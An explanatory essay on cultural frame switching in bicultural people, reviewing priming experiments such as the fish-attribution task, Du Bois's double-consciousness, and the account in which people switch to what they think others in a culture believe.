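# Cultural frame switching as a model of holding two worldviews

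## The question and the terms it needs

Cultural frame switching is a shift in a person's judgments toward those typical of one culture when something around them brings that culture to mind. Psychologists study it in biculturals, people who have absorbed two cultures well enough to think and act within either. In this literature, a frame is a set of linked concepts and assumptions that a person uses to interpret events.

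Many biculturals describe something like this in their own lives. Ying-yi Hong and colleagues, in a 2000 paper that set the pattern for later experiments, quote a Mexican American who spoke Spanish at home with parents and grandparents, was American at school like everyone else, and went home in the afternoon to "be Mexican again". Other accounts are less tidy. *Biculturalism Unpacked* (Nguyen and Benet-Martínez, 2007) quotes someone with several cultural identities that "diverge and converge according to the need of the moment", and a 19-year-old Indian American who feels special for being bicultural but also confused, because the two cultures disagree on matters such as dating and marriage and it seems necessary to choose. A child can speak Spanish at home and English at school for years without conflict, but marriage is harder to divide that way because a person is married in both settings.

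Whether someone who switches cultural frames holds two worldviews or alternates between them depends largely on what "hold" means. The two answers are less opposed than they sound, since nobody can alternate between worldviews without having both in memory.

It also depends on who counts as bicultural, and psychologists have no agreed definition. Loose definitions rely on background or self-description, and include immigrants, international students, indigenous people and partners in mixed marriages. Nguyen and Benet-Martínez prefer a stricter definition that requires a person to have internalized both cultures, not just encountered them. They write about ethnic cultures, but allow that the word could apply to any pair of cultures, including those of two professions or generations.

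### Possessing, using and endorsing a frame

A woman's grandmother taught her that going out with wet hair gives you a cold, and she later learned in biology class that viruses cause colds. She possesses both accounts, meaning that she has both available in memory and could explain either one to a child. One winter morning she tells her son to dry his hair before school or he'll get sick. She is using her grandmother's account at that moment, because it guides her judgment. If someone asks her over dinner what causes colds, she'll say viruses do, and she'll laugh if they bring up wet hair. She endorses only the virus account, meaning that she takes it to be true.

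So she holds both accounts in the sense that she possesses them, but she does not believe both, and she alternates between them in use. Someone who saw her only on the winter morning would get her beliefs wrong, while her dinner conversation alone would leave a listener surprised by how she raises her son.

Nobody can use a frame without possessing it, but otherwise possessing, using and believing a frame can easily occur separately. A historian of medicine may know the theory of the four humors in great detail and believe none of it. The woman believed in viruses throughout that winter morning, but she didn't use that belief when she spoke about the hair.

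Research on biculturals supports distinguishing knowledge of a culture from commitment to it. Benet-Martínez, in *Multiculturalism*, notes that learning a new culture does not always make a person identify with it, and so reserves the term "multicultural identity" for people who feel attachment and loyalty to the cultures they know. Identifying with a culture also differs from endorsing what it teaches. A lapsed Catholic can feel thoroughly Catholic, and a convert can accept a doctrine years before feeling at home among the people who grew up with it. Commitment also varies from one part of life to another. Nguyen and Benet-Martínez describe a Jewish American who follows Anglo-American culture in language and behavior and is very Jewish in values, attitudes and identity. Asking which culture this person "really" holds would be a mistake unless the question specifies a part of life, such as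 language or values.

### How a priming experiment works

A report such as the Mexican American's leaves open whether going home changed how the speaker thought, or only how they talked and behaved. Psychologists try to find out with primes. A prime is a cue, such as a picture or a language, that researchers use to bring one frame to mind before an apparently unrelated task.

In a typical experiment, researchers recruit biculturals, such as Chinese Americans, and randomly assign them to see pictures of American scenes, Chinese scenes, or neutral scenes such as landscapes. Everyone then does a second task, which the researchers present as unrelated to the pictures. Often the task is to explain why someone acted in a certain way. In the best-known version, participants explain why a fish is swimming apart from its group. The researchers then compare the average answers of the three groups.

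Assigning the pictures at random spreads differences among the participants, such as their age or how at home they are in the United States, over the groups. If the groups' averages then differ by more than luck would plausibly produce, the pictures are the likely cause. Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. Students in Beijing and Chicago differ in culture, but they may also differ in wealth, and they answer their questionnaires in different languages. Benet-Martínez points to social class and translation as the problems that experiments on multicultural people can avoid.

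The group shown neutral pictures serves as a control, which makes it possible to tell which prime affected participants' ratings. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that participants rate on a ten-point scale how far group pressure explains someone's conduct, and that the average is 6 after Chinese pictures and 5 after American ones. That gap alone doesn't show which pictures caused it. If the neutral group also averages 5, only the Chinese pictures had an effect. A neutral average of 6 would mean that only the American pictures did, and 5.5 would mean that both did.

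The second task has to look unrelated because participants may otherwise guess the purpose of the experiment. Someone who sees an American flag and is then asked about American values will probably realize what the experimenter is looking for, and may go along with it or resist it. The purpose is harder to guess from a question about a stranger's conduct.

Even a well-run experiment of this kind does not show any one person switching if each participant sees only one set of pictures, because the result is a difference between group averages. The method also measures which explanation participants give, not whether they believe it. A participant who gives a more typically Chinese answer after seeing Chinese pictures may believe it at the time, or may be giving the first explanation that came to mind or the one that other Chinese people would expect to hear. Most of the disagreement over frame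 switching is about which of these is happening.

### Ways of living with two cultures

Before these experiments, psychologists mostly studied biculturals by asking how migrants and minorities adapt. An older view held that people moved away from their old culture to the extent that they moved toward the new one. In 1993 Teresa LaFromboise, Hardin Coleman and Jennifer Gerton reviewed the literature and argued for abandoning that view. They sorted the existing accounts into five models, which Zhang, Xie and Luo (2022) summarize in *Deep Cross-Cultural Reconstruction Process in the Context of Cultural Potential*.

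- Assimilation: people give up their first cultural identity as they acquire a new one, and feel isolated until the new society accepts them.
- Acculturation: people become competent in the new culture, but others go on identifying them with the old one.
- Alternation: people understand both cultures, change their behavior to fit the setting, and belong to both without having to choose.
- Multicultural: people keep a positive identity within their own group while taking part in a larger society made up of several groups.
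- Fusion: the cultures merge into a new one.

LaFromboise and her co-authors emphasize alternation and set out what a person would need to live that way. Benbow and Rutland list the main parts of this bicultural competence: knowledge of each culture's history, institutions and everyday practices; confidence that one can live in both groups without compromising one's identity; the ability to communicate with members of each; a repertoire of suitable roles; and a network of support. The list is demanding, but almost all of it concerns possessing and using a culture. Someone could meet every item and still think that much of what one of the two cultures teaches is false.

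Fusion sounds like the opposite of alternation. Huynh, Nguyen and Benet-Martínez (2011), in *Bicultural Identity Integration*, describe the fused person as subscribing to a third culture made by mixing and recombining the first two. Chicano culture is the usual example. In 1997, Jean Phinney and Mona Devich-Navarro used questionnaires and qualitative methods to look for such types among Mexican American and African American adolescents, and found two, "blended" and "alternating". Both groups felt positively about their cultures, but the alternating teenagers saw a conflict between the two cultures.

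Huynh and colleagues doubt that "blended" or "fused" biculturals and "alternating" ones are two kinds of people. The first two terms describe how people see themselves and the third describes what they do, so one person can fit both descriptions. Their example is someone who feels wholly Jewish American, a product of both cultures, and who speaks Yiddish in some company and mainstream English in the rest. The objection seems right, and it affects how to interpret the experiments. Answers that change with the pictures don't show that a bicultural person's identity is divided, and a report of feeling whole doesn't show that the person uses the same frame in every setting.

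The two labels also leave out endorsement. In 1994 Dina Birman, another researcher in this tradition, described an "instrumental" type of person who is competent in both cultures but identifies with neither. Such people would alternate very smoothly, but neither their conduct nor their sense of identity would show what they took to be true.

### Du Bois on two unreconciled strivings

Nearly a century before that 1993 review, the sociologist and philosopher W. E. B. Du Bois described a doubleness that fits neither alternation nor fusion. In an 1897 article, and again in *The Souls of Black Folk* (1903), he wrote that a Black American always feels "two souls, two thoughts, two unreconciled strivings". He called this experience double-consciousness, a term physicians already used for something quite different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Double Consciousness* traces the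 medical use to an 1817 report on Mary Reynolds, who for about fifteen years alternated between two personalities, neither aware of the other.

Reynolds is an almost pure case of alternation. Du Bois, by contrast, describes two strivings that are always present and in conflict.

Strictly, double-consciousness refers to only part of this, the sense of seeing oneself through the eyes of a society that looks on with contempt and pity. The paper *"Two-ness," Identity, and Agency in Du Bois's Souls* separates it from the "two-ness" of being both American and Black, and treats two-ness as a problem of self-respect. On this reading, many Americans who are not white can neither embrace their American identity nor reject it without disrespecting themselves. The solution is to rework the American ideals until they can endorse them. Knowing both cultures well, or moving easily between them, would not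 solve the problem, because it is about endorsement.

Du Bois hoped the two selves would merge into "a better and truer self", with neither of the older ones lost. This is more demanding than fusion, since a mixed culture can lose much of what went into it.

Scholars dispute how far the description holds. The political scientist Adolph Reed, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, finds it preposterous that millions of people should share one form of divided identity simply because they share a racial status. Ernest Allen sees no clear examples in the book of the "Negro" ideals supposedly at war with American ones, and thinks the real conflict is between white prejudice and the country's professed ideal of equality. Du Bois was also writing about people under Jim Crow, whose doubleness white society had forced on them. The philosopher Robert Gooding-Williams concludes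 that this doubleness can end only when white Americans stop seeing Black Americans as inferior, so Black Americans could not end it by reorganizing their own thinking. The passage is therefore weak evidence about biculturals in general. But it does describe how two outlooks can be active together and stay unreconciled, a possibility that is easy to miss when the choice is framed as holding or alternating.

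### The views to compare

The question also applies beyond ethnic cultures. Some people are fluent in two AI risk frameworks, each a connected set of assumptions about how AI will develop, what could go wrong and what counts as evidence. If such a person finds each framework convincing mainly around people who share it, their decision about which research to fund or which law to support may depend on whom they talked to last.

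Psychologists have three main accounts of how biculturals hold two cultures in mind. In the first, a person's memory contains two bodies of cultural knowledge. A cue activates one, and the person uses it to interpret events until another cue activates the other. In the second, the person has a single set of beliefs and a good idea of what most members of each culture think. A cue changes whose opinion the person goes by, without necessarily changing the person's own beliefs. In the third, biculturals can bring their two cultures together, though researchers disagree about whether this means feeling that the two identities fit or working out how the ideas connect. All three accounts are compatible with an experiment in which people give more typically Chinese answers after seeing Chinese pictures.

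## The view that two cultures take turns in one mind

Ying-yi Hong, Michael Morris, Chi-yue Chiu and Verónica Benet-Martínez set out this view in *Multicultural Minds*, the 2000 article that quotes the Mexican American who went home to "be Mexican again". Most research on culture and thought at the time compared people from different countries. Hong told the Illinois News Bureau that the team instead "looked at how cultures move within a person's mind".

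Hong and her co-authors reject the idea that culture is like a contact lens, constantly affecting whatever a person looks at. Comparing countries makes that idea seem natural, but it doesn't allow for someone who absorbs a second culture. A second lens would have to replace the first or blur it, and people who describe switching report neither.

### What the account assumes

On this view, people store a culture as a loose network of specific theories, with no single outlook behind them all. These are implicit theories, assumptions about how some kind of thing works that people use but usually don't state. The most important ones here are about agency, meaning which kinds of things act on purpose and of their own accord. Morris, Menon and Ames, in *Culturally Conferred Conceptions of Agency*, give the example of a war, which people might attribute to a scheming leader, the will of a nation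 or the wrath of God. They argue that American culture emphasizes the agency of individuals most, while Chinese culture emphasizes that of families, organizations and other groups. In one study they cite, students in Singapore agreed less than Americans did that individuals have free will and follow their own direction, but agreed more with similar statements about organizations.

The main rival to this assumption is that a culture gives people a general style of thinking. On this view, Westerners separate any object from its surroundings, while other peoples see it in context. In the 1980s the psychologist John Berry and colleagues ran an ambitious test of the idea and found that people's scores on one kind of task did not correlate with their scores on another. Morris and colleagues take that failure as a reason to look for many small theories instead of one style. The choice matters for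 biculturals because it is easier to see how someone could pick up a second set of small theories, much as people pick up vocabulary, than how anyone could have two general styles of thinking.

The frame-switching model also rests on the assumption that one person can hold conflicting theories. In a loose network, a person can learn something new without finding and deleting whatever disagrees with it. But the conflict here is milder than the one between wet hair and viruses as causes of colds. Someone can consistently believe that individuals act on their own initiative and that groups do too, and most people probably accept some version of both. The two ideas compete only when a person has to say which of them explains a particular event.

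The account also assumes that conflicting theories cannot guide thought at the same time, so they must take turns. A rough analogy is the drawing that can look like either a duck or a rabbit. A viewer who knows about both animals still sees only one at a time.

### From a picture to an explanation

Suppose a student in Hong Kong sees a photograph of the Great Wall and a few minutes later has to explain why one fish is swimming ahead of some others. The photograph, which is the cue, contains no information about fish or the reasons for behavior, so if it affects the explanation, it presumably does so through the student's existing associations. Recognizing the wall brings China to mind. Activation then spreads to whatever the student connects with China, which may include festivals, a grandparent's advice, and the assumption that groups act as units and individuals respond to them.

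That assumption is now more accessible, meaning that it comes to mind more readily. Some theories are accessible nearly all the time because people use them often, and Morris and colleagues describe how a society keeps them that way. American law is mostly about the rights and responsibilities of individuals, so it gives Americans many occasions to ask what one person did or intended. Traditional Chinese law included provisions for punishing whole groups. Conversation has a similar effect, because when someone points at the supposed culprit after an ambiguous event, other people look there too. A picture of the Great Wall briefly raises accessibility from whatever level the student started with.

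A theory also has to be applicable, meaning that it fits what the person is interpreting. A theory about how groups behave doesn't help someone interpret a picture with no group in it. A 1977 experiment by Tory Higgins, William Rholes and Carl Jones, which didn't involve culture, showed that both conditions matter. Participants memorized some words and then, in what looked like a separate study, read about a man with a taste for dangerous adventures. Those who had memorized words like "adventurous" thought better of him than those who had memorized words like "reckless". Flattering and unflattering words made no such difference when they were unrelated to his conduct.

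If the student's theory about groups is accessible and applicable, the student uses it to conclude that the other fish are chasing the one in front. This can happen without the student noticing. The process requires an ambiguous event, since everyone would explain the picture the same way if it showed a shark.

### The fish task

The fish come from a 1994 study by Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng. They showed students in China and the United States animations of a blue fish near a group of other fish. In some scenes the blue fish joined the group, and in others it swam away or the group caught up with it. The students rated how much internal factors (the fish's own traits and aims) and external factors (the group and situation around it) influenced the blue fish's movements. The Chinese students tended toward external explanations, or attributions, and the Americans toward internal ones.

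Morris and Peng also showed the students scenes with a circle and a rectangle. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, note that the two nationalities did not differ in how they interpreted these scenes. That result counts against a general thinking style, because if Chinese students looked for outside causes everywhere, they should have found them for the shapes too.

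The task is useful because nobody knows why a cartoon fish swims where it does, so viewers have to rely on their own assumptions. It would be less useful if people explained fish and human behavior in unrelated ways, but Morris and Peng found a similar difference in newspaper reports of murders. American reports dwelt on the killer, such as his having "a short fuse", while Chinese reports gave more space to circumstances, such as his isolation from his community. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study that again found similar differences between the two countries in the fish task.

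### Three experiments with biculturals

If Chinese and American students differ because different theories come to mind, then people who have both theories should respond more like one group or the other depending on which culture they have just seen. Hong and her co-authors tested this mainly with students in Hong Kong, which was then, or had just stopped being, a British colony. These students had grown up in Chinese families but also had Western schooling.

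In an experiment with 303 students, some saw American icons such as Superman and the US Capitol, others saw Chinese icons such as the Monkey King and the Great Wall, and a control group saw culturally neutral pictures. They all then looked at a picture of one fish swimming in front of a group and marked on a 12-point scale how confident they were that the fish was leading the others or that the others were chasing it. In a smaller experiment, 75 students explained the fish's position in their own words, and coders sorted the explanations into internal and external.

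*Are Hong Kongese still bicultural?* (Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales, 2025) reports the figures for both experiments. Higher ratings mean more confidence that the fish is leading.

| Pictures shown | Average rating (1 to 12) | Internal explanations in own words |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 6.28 | 52% |
| Neutral | 6.74 | 72% |
| American | 7.22 | 84% |

The groups fall in the predicted order both times, with the neutral group in between, so both sets of pictures seem to have had some effect. The ratings did not move far, and individual answers varied a great deal (the standard deviation was about 2.5 points), so a randomly chosen student from the American group would give a more internal rating than one from the Chinese group only about six times in ten. The students' own words show a larger difference, but about half of those who had seen Chinese pictures still gave an internal explanation,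 and as few as a third of the students may have given answers that depended on the pictures. "Taking turns" suggests a more complete switch than this. The results fit better with cues that change the odds of using one frame, as one would expect if accessibility comes in degrees.

The remaining experiment, with 234 participants, used a story about an overweight boy who ate cake at a buffet with friends, although his doctor had told him to avoid rich food. Participants rated separately how much the boy's disposition and social pressure explained his behavior. Those who had seen Chinese pictures gave more weight to social pressure than those who had seen American ones, but the pictures had no reliable effect on how much weight they gave to his disposition.

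This null result does not fit well with the claim that the two frames cannot guide thought together. If the Chinese frame had displaced the American one, the boy's character should have mattered less as social pressure came to matter more. The fish scale could not have shown a result like this, because it put "leading" and "being chased" at opposite ends, so any move toward one was a move away from the other. A student who thought both were partly true could only mark the middle. The null result may just be due to chance, or to a story that made the boy's weakness for cake too obvious to question. Wang and colleagues later analyzed internal and external questions about fish both together and separately, and found much the same pattern either way. Still, the experiments do not establish that only one theory can operate at a time.

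The two fish experiments first appeared in a 1997 book chapter by Hong, Chiu and a third author, and later papers describe them differently. Wang and colleagues give the sample as 75 for both the 1997 work and the 2000 article. The 2000 article, which Hong and Chiu helped to write, is more reliable, and the arithmetic supports it. The percentages in the table correspond exactly to 13, 18 and 21 people out of 25, so the 75 participants must be the ones who used their own words. A gap in ratings as large as that between 6.28 and 7.22 would arise by chance about one time in five with 25 students in each group, but less than one time in a hundred with about a hundred in each.

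Accounts also differ on how many pictures each group saw and which end of the scale stood for the chase, but neither point affects the finding. A difference over how students were assigned could matter more. According to Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales, the experimenters assigned whole classes to a set of pictures, not individual students. Classmates tend to resemble each other, so 303 students in a handful of classes provide weaker evidence than 303 assigned individually.

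Another possible explanation of all three results is that something in the pictures themselves changed how people thought, whether or not they knew the culture. Wang and colleagues mention a study in which photographs of busy Japanese streets temporarily changed viewers' style of thinking. Ruling this out requires testing people who have had little contact with one of the cultures, which the early experiments did not do.

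### When a cue should have no effect

This account has explanatory value because it predicts both when Chinese pictures will lead to Chinese answers and when they won't. A cultural theory that comes to mind affects an answer only if it is also applicable to the question.

Hong, Benet-Martínez and colleagues (2003), in *Boundaries of Cultural Influence*, tested this by changing the color of a fish. They showed Hong Kong undergraduates cultural pictures, then a group of fish with one in front. The leading fish was a different color from the rest for some students and the same color for others. The cultural pictures affected the students' explanations only when the leading fish stood out. From two studies of this kind, with Hong Kong and Chinese American participants, the researchers concluded that priming worked only when the contrast between individual and group was easy to see.

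The theory predicts this because both competing ideas are about actors. When all the fish look alike, a viewer may see only a shoal with a front and a back, and hardly consider who is influencing whom. When the fish in front is a different color, the picture shows what the researchers call "clearly distinct individual versus group actors". The viewer can then see either a leader with followers or a crowd chasing its victim, depending on which idea is more accessible.

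The result also makes it less likely that students were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A student who guessed that the researchers expected Chinese answers after Chinese pictures could give them regardless of the fish's color. The evidence is not conclusive, because a conspicuous leader might also make the purpose of the experiment easier to guess.

In the Hong Kong study, students who had seen American pictures gave fewer external explanations than the neutral group, but those who had seen Chinese pictures did not give more. The most likely reason is that these students, who were in Hong Kong and reading instructions in Chinese, already had the Chinese theory in mind, so the Chinese pictures added little. If so, the frame that suits a bicultural person's surroundings may be in use before any cue appears.

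A defender of the account can misuse applicability to excuse any failure of priming, by saying that the picture or story did not fit the theory closely enough. The 2003 studies avoid this problem because the researchers decided in advance which fish should produce an effect. The reliability of the effect is disputed. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales failed to find it in six experiments in Hong Kong, three of which used the picture in which the leader stands out, but Wang and colleagues found it among students in Hong Kong and mainland China.

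### Wanting a quick answer

The account also predicts that people will rely more on whichever theory comes to mind first when they want a quick, definite answer, a desire psychologists call the need for closure. This is because interpreting an event through a theory they already have is faster than looking closely at its details. Since the theory that comes to mind first differs between cultures, the need for closure should lead people from different cultures to different interpretations.

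In *Motivated cultural cognition*, Chiu, Hong and colleagues compared North American and Chinese participants. North Americans with a higher need for closure gave more explanations based on a person's character, but not on a group's, while Chinese participants with a higher need for closure gave more based on a group's character, but not on a person's. Hurried, careless thinking alone would not easily explain why North Americans turned to individuals and Chinese participants to groups.

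The comparison was between cultures, so it does not show what happens inside a bicultural person. But the same reasoning suggests that hurry would strengthen whichever frame a bicultural person had been cued to use, and that more time would weaken it. It also suggests that two frames may be unable to guide thought at once only in quick judgments, such as a snap interpretation of a fish. A person with an afternoon to think about why a colleague resigned can consider the colleague's ambitions, then the pressures in the office, and give both some weight in the final judgment.

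### Choosing one's surroundings

Hong and her co-authors argue that bicultural people manage their own switching by choosing what to have around them, rather than passively responding to whatever pictures they see. For example, a new immigrant who wants to adapt quickly can seek out the symbols and situations of the new country, and an expatriate who wants to keep thinking in the ways of home can fill the apartment with its music, food and pictures.

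None of their three experiments tests this claim, because the researchers chose the pictures. But the claim fits what the Mexican American student described, and ordinary decorations may be enough to act as cues. In a 2012 study that Wang and colleagues describe, researchers hung either three bamboo decorations or seven Christmas cards on the walls of a room, and the type of decoration influenced how participants responded. Decorations in a person's own home could plausibly have a similar effect.

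This control is indirect. Someone who puts on Cantonese opera before writing to their parents is choosing what will come easily to mind, but not what to conclude. They also have to decide which frame they want before they choose the music, and the account does not explain how they decide or whether the decision depends on the frame they are already in.

The researchers also warn about cultures that are antagonistic to each other. Their participants could see an American flag or a Chinese dragon without feeling that one was an attack on the other. Where two groups are in open conflict, or one looks down on the other, a symbol may bring to mind the conflict as well as the culture, and a person may react by shifting away from that culture, which psychologists call a contrast response. We should not expect the simple version of the account to hold for the two warring strivings Du Bois described.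 Hong Kong may have become another exception. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales report that the division between "Chinese" and "Western" has become political there since the 2010s, and that after the 2019 protests many young people distanced themselves from customs such as Lunar New Year gatherings. A picture of a dragon may not mean to them what it meant to a student in the 1990s.

### Both frames possessed, one in use

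In this view, a bicultural person always has both frames, and a cue changes only which one they use. This is the strongest part of the view because it explains how people can seem so different at home and at school without assuming that they have two selves or have forgotten what they know.

Frame switching does not show whether people endorse either frame. Morris and colleagues point out that people can take part in an institution without accepting the ideas behind it, and that they often criticize or mock those ideas. But criticism and satire also keep an idea accessible, because people have to think about a view to mock it. People can therefore acquire a theory of agency as one of the "unwanted souvenirs" of living with an institution they dislike, and that theory might well affect how they explain the movements of a fish.

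Wang and colleagues say that in the 2000 research, Chinese icons also made Hong Kong students agree more with Chinese values. Agreeing with a value on a questionnaire is closer to endorsing it than calling a fish a victim of its neighbors. But the students' ratings may also reflect which considerations were easiest to recall just after seeing the icons. A second questionnaire, given days later without the pictures, would be needed to find out whether the students stood by their answers.

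Two people might grow up in Hong Kong with both theories of agency. One thinks that groups and individuals both act, and that each theory is right about part of social life. The other decided years ago that only individuals act and that talk of groups acting is confused. If both theories are still accessible to both people, the pictures could shift their quick explanations of the fish by the same amount.

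## The view that people switch to what others are thought to believe

Someone who thinks that only individuals act can still know that most people in Hong Kong would disagree. On the second account of frame switching, a picture of the Great Wall brings this knowledge to mind. The person then explains the fish's behavior as they think most Chinese people would, while their own belief about groups stays the same.

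A person's perceived consensus is what they think most members of a culture believe. In *Intersubjective Culture*, Chiu, Gelfand and colleagues base their "intersubjective approach" to culture on this idea. Psychologists usually describe a culture by asking its members what they value and averaging the answers. Chiu and colleagues instead ask members what they think most other members value, and argue that people sometimes act on these estimates more than on their own values.

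People have ordinary reasons to switch to what they think others believe. A belief that everyone seems to share looks well tested, which makes it a convenient default for someone who needs an answer quickly. People also have to anticipate how others will react. Chiu and colleagues mention the Japanese proverb that nails that stick up get pounded down. An employee who sees nothing wrong with celebrating a promotion may keep quiet about it because they expect colleagues to resent the celebration. If the colleagues keep quiet about their own promotions for the same reason, their silence will look like disapproval of boasting, even if none of them disapproves.

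### How people misjudge their own culture

Psychologists call this kind of collective mistake pluralistic ignorance. Zou, Tam and Morris (2009), in *Culture as Common Sense*, argue that it usually consists of overestimating how traditional others are. They cite studies showing that white Americans in the 1960s overestimated other whites' support for segregation. Those whose acquaintances were all white overestimated it most, regardless of their own views on segregation.

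Their explanation is that people talking to members of their own group rely on ideas they can assume everyone knows, and these tend to be traditional. A woman who consoles her neighbor with a saying about fate may not believe in fate, but she seems to the neighbor to believe in it. If the neighbor answers with another such saying, both end up overestimating how many people believe in fate.

Surveys show the same gap between what people value and what they think others value. In one that Chiu and colleagues describe, most Japanese respondents preferred being independent to being interdependent, but expected other Japanese people to value interdependence more. In another, South Koreans saw themselves as less collectivist than their compatriots, and Americans saw themselves as less individualist than theirs. Some respondents may have been flattering themselves, but the members of a population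 can't, on average, differ from the population's average, so part of the gap is probably error.

Perceived consensus can also change much faster than values do. According to Zou and colleagues, most Americans during Prohibition thought that most others supported the ban on alcohol, because few people would defend drinking in public. When opinion polls showed how many people privately disliked the law, support fell further.

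### Three comparisons between countries

If culture affects judgment through perceived consensus, then differences between countries should depend on what people think their compatriots believe, not only on their own beliefs. Zou and colleagues tested this prediction on three differences that psychologists had already found.

They first reanalyzed an experiment with 505 students in Arizona and Poland, who imagined a soft-drink company asking them to take part in a survey. Some students rated how likely they would be to agree if they had always, or never, agreed to such requests before, and others if all, or none, of their fellow students had agreed. The Americans gave more weight to their own past behavior and the Poles to that of their peers. The students had also rated behaviors, such as consulting one's family before an important decision, on how common they were in their country and how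 good they were. The Poles rated collectivist behavior as more common in their country than the Americans did in theirs, but the two groups valued it about equally.

The second study used the fish again, with 64 students in Hong Kong and 65 in the United States. The Americans gave more internal explanations, as in earlier research. All the students then read two short theories, one holding that personality mostly determines how people behave and the other that the situation does. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with each theory, and then how much they expected others in their culture to agree.

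| Average agreement (1 to 9) | Hong Kong students | American students |
|---|---|---|
| Personality theory, own view | 5.58 | 5.54 |
| Personality theory, expected of others | 5.69 | 6.46 |
| Situation theory, own view | 4.84 | 4.78 |
| Situation theory, expected of others | 5.75 | 5.05 |

The two groups of students held almost identical views, but each group expected its compatriots to favor the culturally typical theory about a point more than the students themselves did.

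In the third study, 205 Chinese and European American students recalled bad experiences and completed sentences beginning "If only". The Chinese students imagined undoing something they had done, such as ending a relationship, in 43% of their sentences, compared with 27% for the Americans. They also saw their compatriots as more concerned with avoiding losses and mistakes than the Americans saw theirs.

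Zou and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each difference between countries would remain among students with the same idea of what their compatriots believed. For the fish, the effect of country on internal explanations fell from 0.23 to 0.18 on a standardized scale, so perceived consensus accounted for about a fifth of it. The effect fell from 0.16 to 0.10 for the soft-drink survey and from 0.33 to 0.13 for the "If only" sentences. In their abstract, the researchers write that perceived consensus explained the differences as much as personal views did. This understates the result for the first two studies, because the students' personal views did not differ between countries and so could not explain the differences in their responses.

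The comparison may understate the role of personal views, though. Zou and colleagues point out that people tend to rate themselves against the typical person around them. If Americans and Japanese rated their own weight on a scale from "light" to "heavy", the averages could come out the same even though Americans weigh more. Real differences in personal values could disappear in the same way. Comparisons within a country are less prone to this problem because people there share a standard, and these comparisons also show a larger role for perceived consensus. In both Arizona and Poland, students who thought their compatriots were more collectivist paid more attention to their peers and less to their own past conduct, while the students' own collectivism made hardly any difference.

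It is harder to tell whether the students' guesses about their compatriots' beliefs shaped their explanations or followed from them. The students explained the fish before they rated anyone's beliefs, so they may have based their guesses on the answers they had just given. Zou and colleagues tested this reverse order and rejected it because its test statistic was 1.64, below the conventional cutoff of 1.96. But the statistic for the order they favored was exactly 1.96, so the data barely distinguish the two.

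### A letter from Hong Kong or Boston

The fourth study was an experiment with 121 ethnically Chinese students at Hong Kong University, who each received a cover letter introducing the research. Half the letters had the university's own letterhead and named an investigator with a Hong Kong Chinese surname. The others had a Boston University letterhead, named an investigator with an Anglo-American surname, and explained that the students' university was helping an American researcher collect data. Half the students in each condition received the questions in English and half in Chinese, but the language made no difference.

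The students looked at the fish picture and rated how much internal causes and the other fish influenced the fish in front. They then rated how much they agreed with the personality and situation theories, and how much they thought Hong Kong Chinese and Americans would agree. They expected Americans to agree more than Hong Kong Chinese with the personality theory (6.63 against 5.61) and less with the situation theory (5.73 against 6.16). They did not favor either theory themselves.

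This study tested whether the letter changed which beliefs predicted a student's explanation (moderation) and did not repeat the mediation analysis. With the Boston letter, students who thought Americans believed strongly in the personality theory gave more internal explanations, a fairly strong relationship (standardized coefficient 0.55). With the Hong Kong letter, opinions about Americans made no difference. Students who thought Hong Kong Chinese believed strongly in the theory tended to give more internal explanations with the Hong Kong letter (0.24) and fewer with the Boston letter (−0.32). This pattern was weaker, and only the difference between the two coefficients was statistically reliable. The letter did not change the influence of students' personal beliefs, as one would expect if those beliefs are stable.

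Zou and colleagues do not report that the Boston letter made explanations more internal on average, so the study does not demonstrate frame switching in the usual sense. The letters could still have affected individual students if those who thought Americans believed strongly in personality shifted in one direction and the others shifted in the opposite direction, leaving the average unchanged. The study's method can detect such changes, which an experiment comparing only averages would miss.

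The evidence is limited. The researchers tested six interactions between the letter and a belief. Only two were significant, and both only barely. Beliefs about the situation theory did not have the predicted effect. The researchers suggest that people may rely less on these beliefs when they explain behavior, but say this needs more research.

### Pleasing an audience and following a habit

The letters told the students who would read their answers. A student might have thought that an American professor would prefer an explanation about the fish's character, and supplied one. Zou and colleagues checked that the students found both investigators equally friendly and likeable, but people can tailor an answer to a reader without liking that reader more than others. They also cite an earlier study in which people answering a mail survey about a mass murder emphasized the killer's personality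 when the survey came from psychologists and the social context when it came from sociologists.

Such tailoring is impression management when the person knows what the audience wants to hear and chooses to say it. People can also rely on consensus without choosing to, when what "everyone knows" comes to mind first and they use it without asking whose opinion it is. The "If only" sentences fit this explanation better than impression management, since it's hard to see what anyone would gain by regretting a breakup in a typically Chinese way. A study in which Japanese students living in the United States judged line lengths in a typically American way also fits it better. Zou and colleagues compare this to picking up a local accent.

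A person can also consult consensus deliberately without trying to please anyone. Someone unsure of a judgment may check it against what sensible people around them think. Zou and colleagues leave open whether perceived consensus works mainly as a quick default or as a deliberate check.

Cases in which switching hurts the person doing it can help show whether it is deliberate. Zhang, Morris and colleagues (2013) found such a case among Chinese immigrants to the United States speaking English, in *Heritage-culture images disrupt immigrants’ second-language processing through triggering first-language interference*. In their first experiment, 42 students heard a recorded passage about campus life while looking at a Chinese or a white face on a screen, and then gave their own thoughts in English. The students who saw the Chinese face spoke less fluently but felt more at ease, so nerves are an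 unlikely explanation for the lower fluency. The faces had neither effect on European Americans.

In the second experiment, 23 students described pictures of places such as the Great Wall or Mount Rushmore. Chinese pictures again reduced fluency, including when the students spoke about topics unrelated to either culture. Speakers in the first experiment might have slowed down out of consideration for a listener they took to be Chinese, but that would not explain the second result.

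Further experiments looked at word choice. The Chinese for "pistachio" translates literally as "happy nut". According to Smithsonian magazine's *Seeing Pictures of Home Can Make It Harder To Speak*, the researchers showed photographs of objects with such names to 85 students who had been in the country for about three months. Those who had first seen Chinese images were more likely to call pistachios "happy nuts" than those who had seen American or neutral ones. Columbia Business School's *Can Home Culture Images Impair Second Language Skills* adds that some called a bulldozer an "earth moving machine". A student trying to impress an American researcher wouldn't choose to speak like this, and it's hard to think of a Chinese audience that would prefer it.

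Yang and Yang (2013), in *Does Bilingual Fluency Moderate the Disruption Effect of Cultural Cues*, objected that Zhang and colleagues had measured fluency by words per minute, which leaves out pauses, grammar and range of vocabulary. They added that thinking in Chinese may have been a sensible strategy in the experiment where students recognized literal translations faster after Chinese images, because the task required them to search for Chinese compound names. Their main objection was that the students were recent immigrants whose English may have been weak. They doubted that the effect would extend to highly proficient bilinguals, who are good at choosing words from one language even when both are active in their minds.

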